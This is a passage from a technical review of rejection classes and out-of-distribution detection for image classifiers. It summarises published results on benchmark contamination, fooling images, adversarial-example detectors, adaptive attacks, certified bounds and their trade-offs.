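A perfect detector that accepts 95% of known images would also accept most of the Places photographs that contain a known object, giving it an FPR95 of around 57%. EVA02 scored 25.3%, so it must have rejected more than half of these photographs, and the test counted those rejections as correct. A better classifier can therefore get a worse score. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a strong network recognised oranges behind a flying fox, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker network classified the flying fox as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which the test counted as correct.

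Removing the known objects can also change the gap between two methods. On Species, it improved FPR95 by 25.6% for a confidence threshold and by 33.2% for a method based on distances between features. Hidden known objects can also make a learning curve level off as if more data would no longer help.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO by checking 5,879 images themselves for any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They displayed a classifier's five best guesses beside each image to help them remember the classes, and they left out every doubtful image. Such care seems necessary with that many classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 474 images that earlier human checkers had marked as showing no ImageNet class, and found that 197 of them did show one. Checking images for only five leaf diseases is much quicker.

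### Differences in source, and averages

A test can also be too easy because the unfamiliar images differ from the known ones in resolution or file preparation. Including known images from a new source helps expose this problem. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of known objects to their ImageNet test, the AUROC of most methods on near images fell by more than 10%.

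The Fi-ImageNet-1k photographs come from ImageNet itself, so a detector can't reject them by spotting a difference in source. Every combination of network and method that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested on them had an FPR95 of at least 51%, unless it used the correct object names. The shared source is probably only part of the reason. ImageNet's human labellers had already mislabelled all these photographs, and more than half show a close relative of the class they were filed under, such as another breed or a related species.

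Averages can hide such failures. EVA02's lowest FPR95 averages 23% over the 11 older test sets in the comparison. Adding Fi-ImageNet-1k, where the rate is 65%, raises the average only to 26%. A developer should report results for each source separately and judge the classifier by its worst result among the sources users are likely to send images from.

### Do the gains hold with a thousand classes?

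The benefit of training on unfamiliar images is much less certain for ImageNet classifiers than for small ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure improved detection only slightly on near images and slightly worsened it on far ones. RegMixup, which varies the known training images and uses no unfamiliar ones, came close to outlier exposure on near images, with an AUROC of 0.841, and beat it on far ones, with 0.908. ASH, which only adjusts an ordinary network's features at test time, reached 0.939 on far images but 0.824 on near ones.

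Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier training with all 1,000 classes. They found it hard to collect training outliers that did not overlap with the test images, and they knew of no such method that had succeeded at that scale. Shen and colleagues have since tested it, using outliers from the large ImageNet.

| Method | Trains on unfamiliar images | FPR95 | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
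| Confidence threshold | No | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ (feature distances) | No | 49.5% | 68.7% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 61.9% | 75.9% |
| VPC, the best of eight earlier outlier methods | Yes | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| RecOE (Shen and colleagues), network frozen | Yes | 46.8% | 68.7% |
| RecOE, whole network retrained | Yes | 36.3% | 75.7% |

All eight earlier outlier methods did worse than Mahalanobis++, which needs no unfamiliar images. RecOE did better than Mahalanobis++ overall because its FPR95 was 30 points lower on near images, though it did slightly worse on far images.

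Part of RecOE's advantage may come from better features for the known classes rather than from the unfamiliar images. With the network frozen, RecOE had almost the same AUROC as Mahalanobis++. Most of the gain appeared only after retraining, which also raised accuracy on the known classes by seven points. Testing Mahalanobis++ on a network retrained with known images alone would show how much of the gain comes from those better features.

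Training data collected at this scale may also overlap with the test data. SSB-hard, one of the two near test sets in OpenOOD, takes its 980 categories from the large ImageNet, so anyone who trains on that collection has to remove those categories from the training data before using the test. RecOE's lead over outlier exposure shrank from 26 points of FPR95 to 6 in the test with 100 known classes, where all the training images came from the standard ImageNet.

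For a classifier with hundreds of varied classes, it makes sense to run a method like Mahalanobis++ on the held-out sources before collecting anything. If a rejection class trained on several thousand images can't beat it on those sources, the developer should probably change the method or look for images that resemble the classifier's own classes before adding further general photographs.

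## What happens when attack images are added to the rejection class?

Training a classifier to reject attack images usually helps it catch more images from the same attack if the attacker made them for a different network. It helps much less when the attacker searches for new images that get past the retrained classifier. Most of the direct tests date from 2014 to 2017 and used handwritten digits. The best result came from a test on ImageNet photographs, but that test covered only one way of making attack images.

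### Retraining on fooling images

To test a rejection class against their own fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues put images that had fooled one network into an extra class and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. They then evolved new images to fool the new network, and these could go into the extra class for another round.

The attack images in these trials were evolved patterns rather than images of static. A small program sets each pixel's brightness or colour from its position, and evolution alters the program instead of the pixels. The results often have symmetry and repeated shapes. Half of the images in the extra class came from the end of an evolutionary run and half from the start, when the patterns were still simple.

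The digit network had about 6,000 training images per digit. Nguyen and colleagues started the extra class with 6,000 fooling images and added 1,000 in each later round. They trained 15 networks in total, including the original. The table shows some of the rounds listed in *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. The third column is calculated from the error rates with and without fooling images.

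| Network | Fooling images in training | Held-out fooling images misclassified | Error on ordinary digits | Median confidence in newly evolved images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0.94% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 2.5% | 0.87% | 97.42% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 1.4% | 0.83% | 72.52% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 0.1% | 0.98% | 76.13% |
| 12 | 16,000 | 0.0% | 0.98% | 99.97% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 0.1% | 0.95% | 99.15% |

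By the last round, fooling images made up 24% of the training set. The network misclassified only about 2 of the 2,300 held-out fooling images, but 200 generations of evolution still produced new ones that it classified as digits with a median confidence of 99%. Confidence dipped in two rounds and recovered in the next round each time.

A developer who tested the last network only on fooling images from earlier rounds would have thought the defence worked. Old fooling images are an easy test for any new network, even one without a rejection class. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ordinary digit networks that differed only in their random starting values, then evolved fooling images on one of them. Only 27% of those images got the same label from both networks with at least 99% confidence.

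### Why photographs did better than digits

For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as class 1,001, about seven times as many as in a normal class. The network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. When the fooling images did not outnumber the images in a normal class, retraining did not prevent fooling.

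The weight can't explain why digits did so much worse, since the 9,000 images were 0.7% of the ImageNet training set, while even 24% was not enough for digits. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. This seems plausible, since a digit is a few strokes on a plain background, and the patterns that the network classified as a 1 tended to contain vertical bars.

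They also tested the retrained ImageNet network on 70 images from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures with the same kind of program by choosing the ones they like. These pictures show recognisable objects, and although the network had not trained on any like them, it put 45 of the 70 in the fooling class. It had therefore learned features common to images from this kind of program, which helps to explain why the network was harder to fool with evolved images after retraining.

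Nguyen and colleagues tested the retrained network only with new patterns from the same kind of program, so the result doesn't show how it would cope with fooling images made in other ways. Their third method for making such images adjusts the pixels directly in whatever direction raises the network's confidence. It raised an ordinary ImageNet network's confidence to 99.99%.

A low median can also hide successful attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images of static to fool the original ImageNet network, the median confidence was 21.6%, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes they produced images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. An attacker who doesn't care which class the network picks needs only one such image. Low confidence also doesn't guarantee rejection, because the rejection class may score even lower.

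### Altered digits as a rejection class

An adversarial example is harder to separate from the known classes than a fooling image, because it starts as a genuine image of one of them. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that such images must still differ statistically from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would get them right. This argument is not conclusive, because their digit network got 0.8% of ordinary test digits wrong, so an image does not have to be unusual to be misclassified.

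They trained an ordinary network, computed altered versions of its training digits, and trained a second network with the altered digits in an outlier class. Altered digits made up a third of each training batch. They then computed new attacks on the second network, which is a fairer test than reusing the old images.

Grosse and colleagues used two attacks. The fast gradient method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts every pixel by the same small amount, which the table gives on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. JSMA changes only a few pixels, chosen one at a time for their effect on the output. The network classified most of the remaining images correctly.

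| Attack images in training | Attack on the finished network | Rejected | Assigned to a wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack | Fast gradient, shift of 0.28 | 99.91% | 0.08% |
| Same attack | JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 83.76% | 16.22% |
| JSMA only | Fast gradient, shift of 0.1 | 77.16% | 20.8% |
| JSMA only | Fast gradient, shift of 0.275 | 96.6% | 2.95% |
| Fast gradient only | JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 9.63% | 90.37% |

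A network trained on JSMA images also rejected most fast gradient images, but the reverse did not hold. Grosse and colleagues suggest that fast gradient images lie off to one side of the ordinary digits, while JSMA images lie between the digit classes. As evidence, they note that the network trained on JSMA images, unlike the one trained on fast gradient images, also rejected many ordinary digits that it would otherwise have mistaken for other digits.

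Like other rejection images, attack images on one side of the known classes don't teach the classifier to reject inputs on the other sides. A developer who wants to include attack images should therefore probably choose attacks that make small changes near the boundaries between classes.

The outlier class lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network rejected about 0.5% of these digits. Grosse and colleagues also tested the outlier class on Android malware, where an attacker alters a program's features instead of pixels. The JSMA attack still succeeded against the retrained network, but it had to change up to 5.8 features instead of 2.3.

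### Grading the label by the size of the change

A network that learns to reject every altered image, however small the change, may also reject genuine images that are slightly unusual. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, tried to avoid this with a NULL class whose target probability rises with the size of the change.

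The targets are based on a measurement of how many pixels an attacker would have to change to fool a network trained briefly on ordinary images. Suppose changing up to 5% of the pixels fools the network on 30% of the validation images. A training image with 5% of its pixels altered then gets a target of 0.3 for NULL, and the original class and the other known classes share the remaining 0.7.

For digits, Hosseini and colleagues normally gave the correct class a target of 0.9 and split 0.1 among the other nine. In this example, the correct digit would get 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7), the other nine digits would share 0.07, and NULL would get 0.3. The network therefore learns to read a slightly altered 4 as a 4, and to reject it only when the changes are large enough.

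Hosseini and colleagues also computed new attack images against the current network throughout training, whereas Grosse and colleagues computed theirs from the initial network. On average, half of the images the network trained on were altered. Hosseini and colleagues also tried equal-probability training, as in outlier exposure. This made the classifier more robust, but the trade-off between accuracy and detection was worse than with the NULL class.

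The attackers in the tests had no access to the defended network's parameters. They trained their own network on 100 labelled digits, with another 50 for validation, and used it to compute attack images. When they could change 10% of the pixels, 66% of their attempts to make an ordinary digit network output a specific wrong digit succeeded. None of the transferred attacks on digits worked against the network with a NULL class.

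Traffic signs were harder to defend than digits. With 43 kinds of sign as the known classes, attacks that changed a few pixels almost never succeeded, but attacks that made small changes to every pixel succeeded up to 10% of the time. The network generally read lightly altered signs correctly and rejected heavily altered ones, so the mistakes were on moderately altered signs. With the NULL class added, accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 97.77% to 97.37%, while accuracy on ordinary digits rose from 99.35% to 99.46%.

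Some attackers could also send images to the defended network and see which label it returned. This helped them little, because the network returned NULL for most of their altered images, which revealed little about the boundaries between its known classes. These results are encouraging against an attacker with 100 digits and no inside knowledge, but they don't show how the defence would fare against someone with a copy of the network.

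### Rejecting attacks without training on them

Roos trained networks to classify digits without using any attack images. Half of the training images were null images made from noise, mixed digits or shuffled digits. These were meant to shrink the regions of the known classes, as in the three-pixel example. The best networks rejected nearly all the attack images and remained accurate on ordinary digits.

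However, Roos tested them with one simple attack, computed on a different network. Grosse and colleagues' outlier class also did well in that kind of test, rejecting every fast gradient image with a shift of 0.275 and 97% of JSMA images when they computed the attacks on a network without an outlier class. Roos's result therefore suggests that a developer doesn't need attack images to catch simple, transferred attacks on digits, but it is weak evidence about attacks computed on the defended network.

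### An attack aimed at the rejection class

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used adaptive attacks to defeat all ten of the methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples, including Grosse and colleagues' outlier class.

Their method searches in many steps for the smallest change to an image that makes a network choose a particular wrong class. A rejection class barely complicates the search, because it adds only one more output that has to stay below the output for the attacker's chosen class, as the outputs for the other known classes already do. The attacker doesn't need to know which images the developer used to train the rejection class.

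Carlini and Wagner trained the outlier class on images from their own attack to give it a good chance of working. They tested it on digits against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. They measured how much an attack changed an image as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| What the attacker knows | Result with the outlier class | Average change, ordinary network | Average change, with outlier class |
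|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original network, not the defence | Network rejects 98.5% of attack images | 2.05 | – |
| The defended network and its parameters | All attacks succeed | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| The type of defence, but not the trained network | 98% of attacks succeed | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The 98.5% detection rate and the 100% success rate come from the same attack method, but the attacker computed the images on the original network for the first and on the defended network for the second. With the outlier class, the attacker had to change each pixel by 0.081 instead of 0.073, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, if the change is spread evenly over all 784 pixels.

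On CIFAR-10, the outlier class failed even when the attacker didn't know about it. To catch 70% of the attack images, the network had to reject 40% of ordinary ones. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images were attacks, it would correctly reject 70 and wrongly reject 3,960. When the attacker knew about the outlier class, the size of the change needed to fool the network rose by less than 5%.

Moving the rejection decision to a separate network did not solve the problem. Carlini and Wagner tested a separate detector trained to tell ordinary digits from altered ones. They treated the classifier and detector as one classifier with an extra class and ran the same search. Every attack succeeded, with an average change of 2.31. Another detector, which used a CIFAR-10 network's internal features, raised the necessary change by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered photographs still looked identical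 to the originals.

They also challenged the statistical argument behind the outlier class. Grosse and colleagues had found that a statistical test could distinguish a set of 50 to 100 altered digits from ordinary ones. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the same test showed no difference in sets of 100 digits, or even in a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The altered images may still differ from ordinary ones in ways the test could not detect.

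Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a note to their paper that attacks based on this kind of search defeat their approach, but point out that these attacks take more computation. The extra computation may deter someone attacking thousands of images in a hurry, but it is less of an obstacle for an attacker who needs only one image to work.

### Attackers without access to the network

Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded 98% of the time without access to the trained network, while Hosseini and colleagues blocked every transferred attack on digits. The two tests assumed very different attackers, which may explain the gap. Carlini and Wagner's attacker used half of the digit training set to train a network with the same kind of outlier class, while Hosseini and colleagues' attacker started with 100 labelled digits.

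The defences also differed, and Carlini and Wagner did not test the graded NULL class. That class may be stronger than an outlier class built from a single batch, because it is trained on fresh attack images throughout. Only a test with a better-equipped attacker could show whether it is.

The attack was harder without access to the network. It required an average change of 5.3, more than twice what the attacker needed with full access, and Carlini and Wagner say that people can begin to notice changes to digits at about 3.8. A person checking the images might therefore spot many of these attacks. Most of this protection came from keeping the network's parameters secret. The outlier class added little, because the attacker needed a change of 5.1 even against an ordinary network.

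### Why results on digits can mislead

All these defences did well on digits in at least some tests, perhaps partly because of how the dataset was made. Its creators centred each digit in a larger frame, so the pixels around the border are almost always black. Carlini and Wagner found that attacks tend to leave traces of grey there. One detector they examined worked on digits only because of these traces, and it found no difference between ordinary and altered images on CIFAR-10.

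A rejection class could learn the same shortcut. Random noise also puts grey in the border, so the shortcut might help explain how Roos's networks caught attacks they had not been trained on, although Roos's test did not isolate the effect. An attacker who knows about the shortcut can avoid it by leaving the border unchanged. A developer should therefore repeat any promising result on photographs before relying on it.

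### Training on a mixture of attacks

Many defences catch only the attacks their developers anticipated, so an attacker can get around them by switching methods. Kallis (2023), in *Detecting and Defending Against Different Families of Adversarial Example Attacks*, tried to cover more attacks with a "none of the above" class trained on mixed images. One version combined images altered by different attacks. Another, based on SaliencyMix, pasted the part of an image that matters most for its classification into another image.

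Kallis tested the networks with ten attacks, including versions of Carlini and Wagner's. On average, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the best network trained on combined attacks, compared with 31% against the best SaliencyMix network and 77% against a comparison network that blended images more simply. Mixing attacks therefore looks more promising than training on one attack at a time.

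However, an attacker can use some of the ten attacks more often than others. An average of 12% could mean that each attack succeeds about 12% of the time, or that nine succeed 2% of the time and the tenth always succeeds. In the second case, an attacker who tries all ten will always get through. A stricter measure is the share of images on which at least one of the ten attacks succeeds.

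## Can collecting examples keep pace with new attack methods?

Collecting past attack images probably cannot keep pace with an attacker who adapts to the finished classifier, though it can help against attackers who reuse old images or methods. Developers get better protection by generating new attacks throughout training, but the evidence for this mostly covers attacks that alter images in the same way and by the same amount as those used in training.

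### Why the attacker has the advantage

The developer has to choose the rejection set before releasing the classifier, while the attacker can search the finished network for weaknesses. Retraining on the attacker's images only gives the attacker a new network to search. Nguyen and colleagues could still fool their digit network after 15 rounds of retraining.

The attacker also needs to succeed only once. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 of them has a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who searches systematically usually does better, because they can learn from each failed attempt which changes bring the image closer to acceptance.

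There are also reasons to expect collecting examples to work. Different attacks may leave similar traces, so a network trained on a few of them could reject many. Even an imperfect rejection class may make attacks too slow or too visible to be worthwhile. Many classifiers also mainly face people who photograph the wrong thing by mistake, rather than attackers.

### Attacks that start from an unfamiliar image

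Most research on adversarial examples starts with a genuine image of a known class, but an attacker can also alter an unfamiliar image, such as a company logo, until the classifier accepts it. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Better the Devil you Know*. They changed each pixel by at most 8 or 16 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, searching for changes that made the network choose a randomly chosen class.

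They attacked two detectors, each with a threshold that accepted 95% of known images. The first, ODIN, adjusts the image and the softmax to make unfamiliar images stand out, then applies its threshold to the network's confidence. The second was the classifier that Lee and colleagues trained with generated outliers.

The last column of the table is for a classifier that has no detector and was trained by adversarial training. The developer repeatedly alters known images to attack the current network, and trains the network to label the altered images correctly.

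| Starting images | ODIN misses, 8 steps | ODIN misses, 16 steps | Lee and colleagues' detector misses, 8 steps | Attacks that reach the chosen class despite adversarial training, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | – | – | – | 22.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 54.9% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 46.3% |
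| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 87.9% |

ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images in every unfamiliar set. Both detectors reject images with low confidence, so the attack evades them by raising confidence. ODIN's good result on altered noise depended on the type of network, since almost all the noise got through with another type.

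Lee and colleagues' detector held up better, but this may partly reflect a weak attack. Even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on changes to the images, the miss rate did not approach 100%. They suspect that the network's gradients gave the attack's search too little information. If so, a different kind of search might succeed more often.

Adversarial training protected much better against attacks that started from images of the known classes than against attacks that started from other images. In a similar test on a digit classifier, attacks that started from digits produced the attacker's chosen class 1.5% of the time, while attacks that started from ImageNet photographs produced it 97.2% of the time.

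These attacks can also work on physical objects. Sehwag and colleagues printed custom signs, and in 95.2% of attempts a traffic-sign classifier mistook them for the traffic sign the researchers had chosen. They did not limit how much the design could change within the altered area.

### Does training on one source protect against others?

Sehwag and colleagues then added a rejection class and trained it on 5,000 unfamiliar images, both unaltered and altered by attacks computed during training. When the rejection set contained ImageNet photographs, attacks that started from other ImageNet photographs reached the attacker's chosen class 7.4% of the time, down from 44.9%.

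Some of the protection carried over to other sources. Training a network on VOC12 photographs reduced the success rate of attacks that used ImageNet photographs from 44.9% to 15.8%. Varied photographs protected against attacks from other sources better than handwritten digits did, and using all four sources together worked best. Accuracy on ordinary known images fell by at most 1 percentage point with one source and 3.1 with all four.

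This is good evidence that attacks from different starting images have something in common, but the training and test attacks used the same method and the same limit on pixel changes. The success rate also counts only images that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class. If an attack aimed for "cat" and the classifier answered "dog", the attack counted as a failure even though the classifier had not rejected the image. The classifier could therefore have missed more than 7.4% of the attacks.

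### Attackers who can only send images

If a developer keeps the network's parameters secret, attackers have to rely on its outputs. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service this way, using 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise. They got each image classified under all four objectionable categories, which included "explicit" and "gore", with 3,000 queries on average. The service returned confidence scores, which make such attacks easier, so hiding the scores and limiting queries would probably make the attack harder.

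A null answer can also deprive the attacker of information. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences, two of which can return a null label instead of a class. Neither trains a rejection class. BUZz runs several networks on differently transformed versions of the image and returns null unless they all agree. "The Odds are Odd" adds random noise to copies of the image and returns null if a statistical test on the resulting logits suggests an attack.

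In Mahmood and colleagues' strongest test, the attacker had all the training images and could query the defended classifier for labels. The attacker trained a copy of the classifier on those labels, computed attack images against the copy and sent them to the real classifier. Mahmood and colleagues measured how much each defence raised the share of attack images that the classifier handled correctly.

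Against the attack that worked best on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, BUZz with eight networks raised this share by 66.7 percentage points, and Odds raised it by 31.9. The other seven defences gained less than 25 points against any attack on CIFAR-10.

Mahmood and colleagues attribute part of this success to the null label. The attacker's copy has no null output, so the attacker can't use images labelled null to train it. Hosseini and colleagues saw a similar effect with their NULL class.

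The protection may be weaker if the attacker's copy of the classifier also has a null option. Mahmood and colleagues argue against giving the copy one, but Carlini and Wagner gave their copy an outlier class, and their attacks on digit images succeeded 98% of the time.

The best defence, BUZz with eight networks, lost 17 points of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a far larger drop than a rejection class usually causes. Odds lost less accuracy but was less dependable. Averaged over attackers with different amounts of training data, it gained 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on small pictures of clothing.

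### Computing attacks during training

A fixed collection of attack images becomes outdated as soon as the network changes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, avoid this by computing attacks on the current network throughout training. Their classifier has a rejection class and the loss

L = L_known + λ · average over rejection images of max_δ [−log y_{K+1}(x + δ)]

L_known is the usual loss on known images, and y_{K+1}(x + δ) is the rejection output for a rejection image x after a change δ. The maximum is over all changes that shift each pixel by no more than a set amount, so the network trains on the change that lowers its rejection output most. In practice, a multi-step search approximates this maximum. ATOM applies this search to half of each batch and leaves the other half unaltered.

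ATOM also chooses which images to attack. Before each pass, it draws 400,000 web images and sorts them by rejection output, from lowest to highest. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it skips the first 50,000 and trains on the next 100,000. With CIFAR-100, it skips the first 200,000. These numbers came from tests on a separate set of web images. Skipping the images with the lowest rejection output, which are the hardest, may help because some of them show known objects.

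The table gives FPR95 averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images. ACET is an earlier method that also trains on attacked outliers but selects them at random. The attacker has full access to the network.

| Known classes | Change to the unfamiliar images | Outlier exposure | ACET | ATOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 3.7% | 12.3% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary damage, such as blur | 56.3% | 66.9% | 25.3% |
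| CIFAR-10 | Small attack on every pixel | 99.9% | 74.5% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Damage and attack | 100.0% | 96.9% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 49.2% | 50.9% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary damage | 100.0% | 99.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small attack on every pixel | 100.0% | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Damage and attack | 100.0% | 99.7% | 93.4% |

Outlier exposure gave almost no protection against attacks, even with CIFAR-10, where it rejected unattacked unfamiliar images very well. ATOM needed both of its parts, selecting outliers and training on attacks, to do better. On attacked images with CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was about 44% when the outliers were random and 99.9% when training included no attacks.

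An FPR95 of 20.6% is still high for a security measure. If each unfamiliar image gives an attacker an independent 20.6% chance of success, ten images give a 90% chance of at least one success. During training, ATOM also applies attacks only to unfamiliar images, so its loss doesn't train the network to handle an altered image of a known class.

RODEO trains its detector on attacked versions of both the known images and the outliers it generates. The outliers add variety to the images being attacked, but the attacks used in training are still small changes to pixels.

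### Damaged photographs from ordinary users

Careless users send blurred, dark and noisy photographs, not computed attacks. In the damage tests above, Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each unfamiliar image, using 15 kinds of damage at five levels, and then used the version with the lowest rejection output. This is much harsher than ordinary use, where a person sends one photograph with whatever damage it has.

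ATOM's training included none of this damage, yet it cut FPR95 from 56% to 25% with CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement must have come from choosing harder outliers, because a version trained without attacks did about as well as ATOM on both damaged and undamaged images. With CIFAR-100, however, ATOM still accepted 93% of the damaged images.

For a classifier whose users mean no harm, choosing good rejection images therefore seems more useful than training on attacks. None of these studies measured how many users attack a deployed classifier, or how many adapt when their first attempt fails, so the developer has to judge both from what an attacker could gain. Few people would benefit from getting a plant disease classifier to accept a photo of a tractor, but someone might well want to get a banned picture past a content filter.

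### Proving that no small change works

An attack may exist even if a search fails to find it. GOOD, a method that Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein published in 2020, instead calculates an upper limit on the network's confidence over all allowed changes. It starts with a range of possible values for each pixel and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit of the network could take.

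Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest possible value is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and its highest is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The ranges at the last layer put an upper limit on the network's confidence, and GOOD trains the network to keep that limit low for unfamiliar images.

The limit is often too pessimistic because the calculation lets a and b vary independently, but in a real network both may depend on the same pixels. Over many layers, the ranges can grow so wide that the limit is useless. Training the network to keep the ranges narrow restricts what it can learn.

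ProoD, a later method from the same researchers, needs a proof only for a separate yes-or-no network that estimates a, the probability that an image belongs to a known class. An ordinary classifier divides a among the known classes, and ProoD spreads the remaining 1 − a evenly over them, as in outlier exposure. If the proof shows that a stays below 0.2 and there are ten known classes, every class probability stays below 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, whatever the ordinary classifier outputs.

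Each of these proofs covers only one starting image. A low limit for one photograph of a pear leaf doesn't guarantee a low limit for the next, and images that resemble the known classes may have no useful limit. Attackers can also exceed the size of change the proof covers by drawing a fooling image from scratch or covering part of a picture with a sticker.

Sehwag and colleagues showed how narrow such a guarantee can be. They tested a digit classifier trained for provable protection on images close to digits. Attacks that started from digits reached the chosen class 0.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% for attacks that started from ImageNet photographs under the same limit on changes.

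### Is detecting an attack easier than classifying correctly?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to reject an altered leaf image than to name the leaf's disease, even though rejection only requires noticing that something is wrong. Given a detector that works for changes up to some size, he constructs a classifier that is correct for changes up to half that size.

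Suppose a detector classifies an unaltered leaf correctly. For any change of up to 8 steps per pixel, it either rejects the leaf or still names the right disease. An attacker now alters the leaf by up to 4 steps per pixel. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it accepts the image, return its answer, which must be correct because the image is within 8 steps of the original.
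2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4 steps of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and return the answer for that image.

The search must succeed because the original leaf is within 4 steps and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, so the detector is also correct about that image.

The search makes the classifier unusable in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each could move to any of nine levels, so there may be about 10^2931 images to check.

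But the construction needs no extra training data. Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of data, rather than computing power, limits how robust classifiers can be. If that is right, a modest set of attack images is unlikely to produce an excellent detector when the same data can't produce a classifier that withstands changes half as large.

The theorem also gives a way to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly misclassified 5% of ordinary images, rejected 20% of them and missed 19% of attacks. Even if these errors never overlap, the detector should handle at least 56% of images correctly. The theorem implies that it could be converted into a classifier that gets at least 56% right under attacks half as large, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of got 10% right. Either the detector was a huge breakthrough or its developers had not tested it with a strong enough attack.

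Tramèr checked 14 detectors in this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best available. One of the 12 was the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues, whose results on digits implied at least 98% accuracy against image changes for which the best classifier reached 94%. Many of the original tests used only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of worst-case performance.

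Results are more consistent for methods with proofs. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier was provably correct on 39% of images for changes of up to 4 steps per pixel. A certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8 steps, almost exactly what the factor of two predicts.

The theorem covers only altered images of known classes, and it does not show that detecting them is impossible. A leaf classifier could in principle reject every altered photograph of a tractor without being able to classify altered leaves correctly. Rejecting attacks that start from unfamiliar images might therefore be easier, although Sehwag and colleagues show that existing detectors often fail to do so.

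### How much does rejection add?

Allowing rejection can still make an attack harder. In a 2023 paper on rejecting altered images, Chen and colleagues analyse a classifier that rejects any image too close to the boundary between two classes. Suppose every genuine image is at least 6 units from the boundary and the classifier rejects everything within 2 units of it. A change of up to 4 units then leaves the answer unchanged. A larger change may lead to a rejection, but the attacker needs a change of more than 8 units to get a wrong answer, whereas just over 6 could be enough without rejection.

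A wider rejection zone would force the attacker to make a larger change, but smaller changes could also make the classifier reject an image. With a zone of 4 units on each side, a change of 2 units could be enough.

Their method, CPR, applies this idea to an adversarially trained network. For each incoming image, it searches nearby for an image that the network would classify differently, and rejects the incoming image if it finds one. CPR doesn't train a rejection class or need a collection of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, it takes ten search steps per image, so it is much slower than an ordinary classifier.

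Chen and colleagues combined several adaptive attacks and counted a failure if any of them produced a wrong answer, or if the classifier rejected or misclassified the unaltered image. The larger attacks in the table allow changes a third larger than in training for digits and twice as large for CIFAR-10. CCAT is the earlier defence that could reject almost any digit after a tiny change.

| Method | Digits, attack size used in training | Digits, larger attack | CIFAR-10, attack size used in training | CIFAR-10, larger attack |
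|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 8.4% | 100% | 50.0% | 89.5% |
| CCAT | 16.8% | 24.5% | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 3.9% | 9.6% | 43.3% | 82.9% |

CPR helped a lot against the larger attacks on digits but only modestly on CIFAR-10. A version with a different kind of adversarial training still failed on 78.1% of CIFAR-10 images under the larger attack. The larger attacks, which Chen and colleagues call "unseen", are bigger versions of the same kind of change, so the results don't show how well CPR would handle a rotated image or a sticker.

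CPR achieved its low failure rate on digits without refusing every slightly altered image. When Chen and colleagues also counted an image as a failure if a change of up to 5% of the allowed size could cause a rejection, CPR's rate at the training size was still 3.9%, while CCAT's rose from 16.8% to 92.6%.

### Learning from the incoming images

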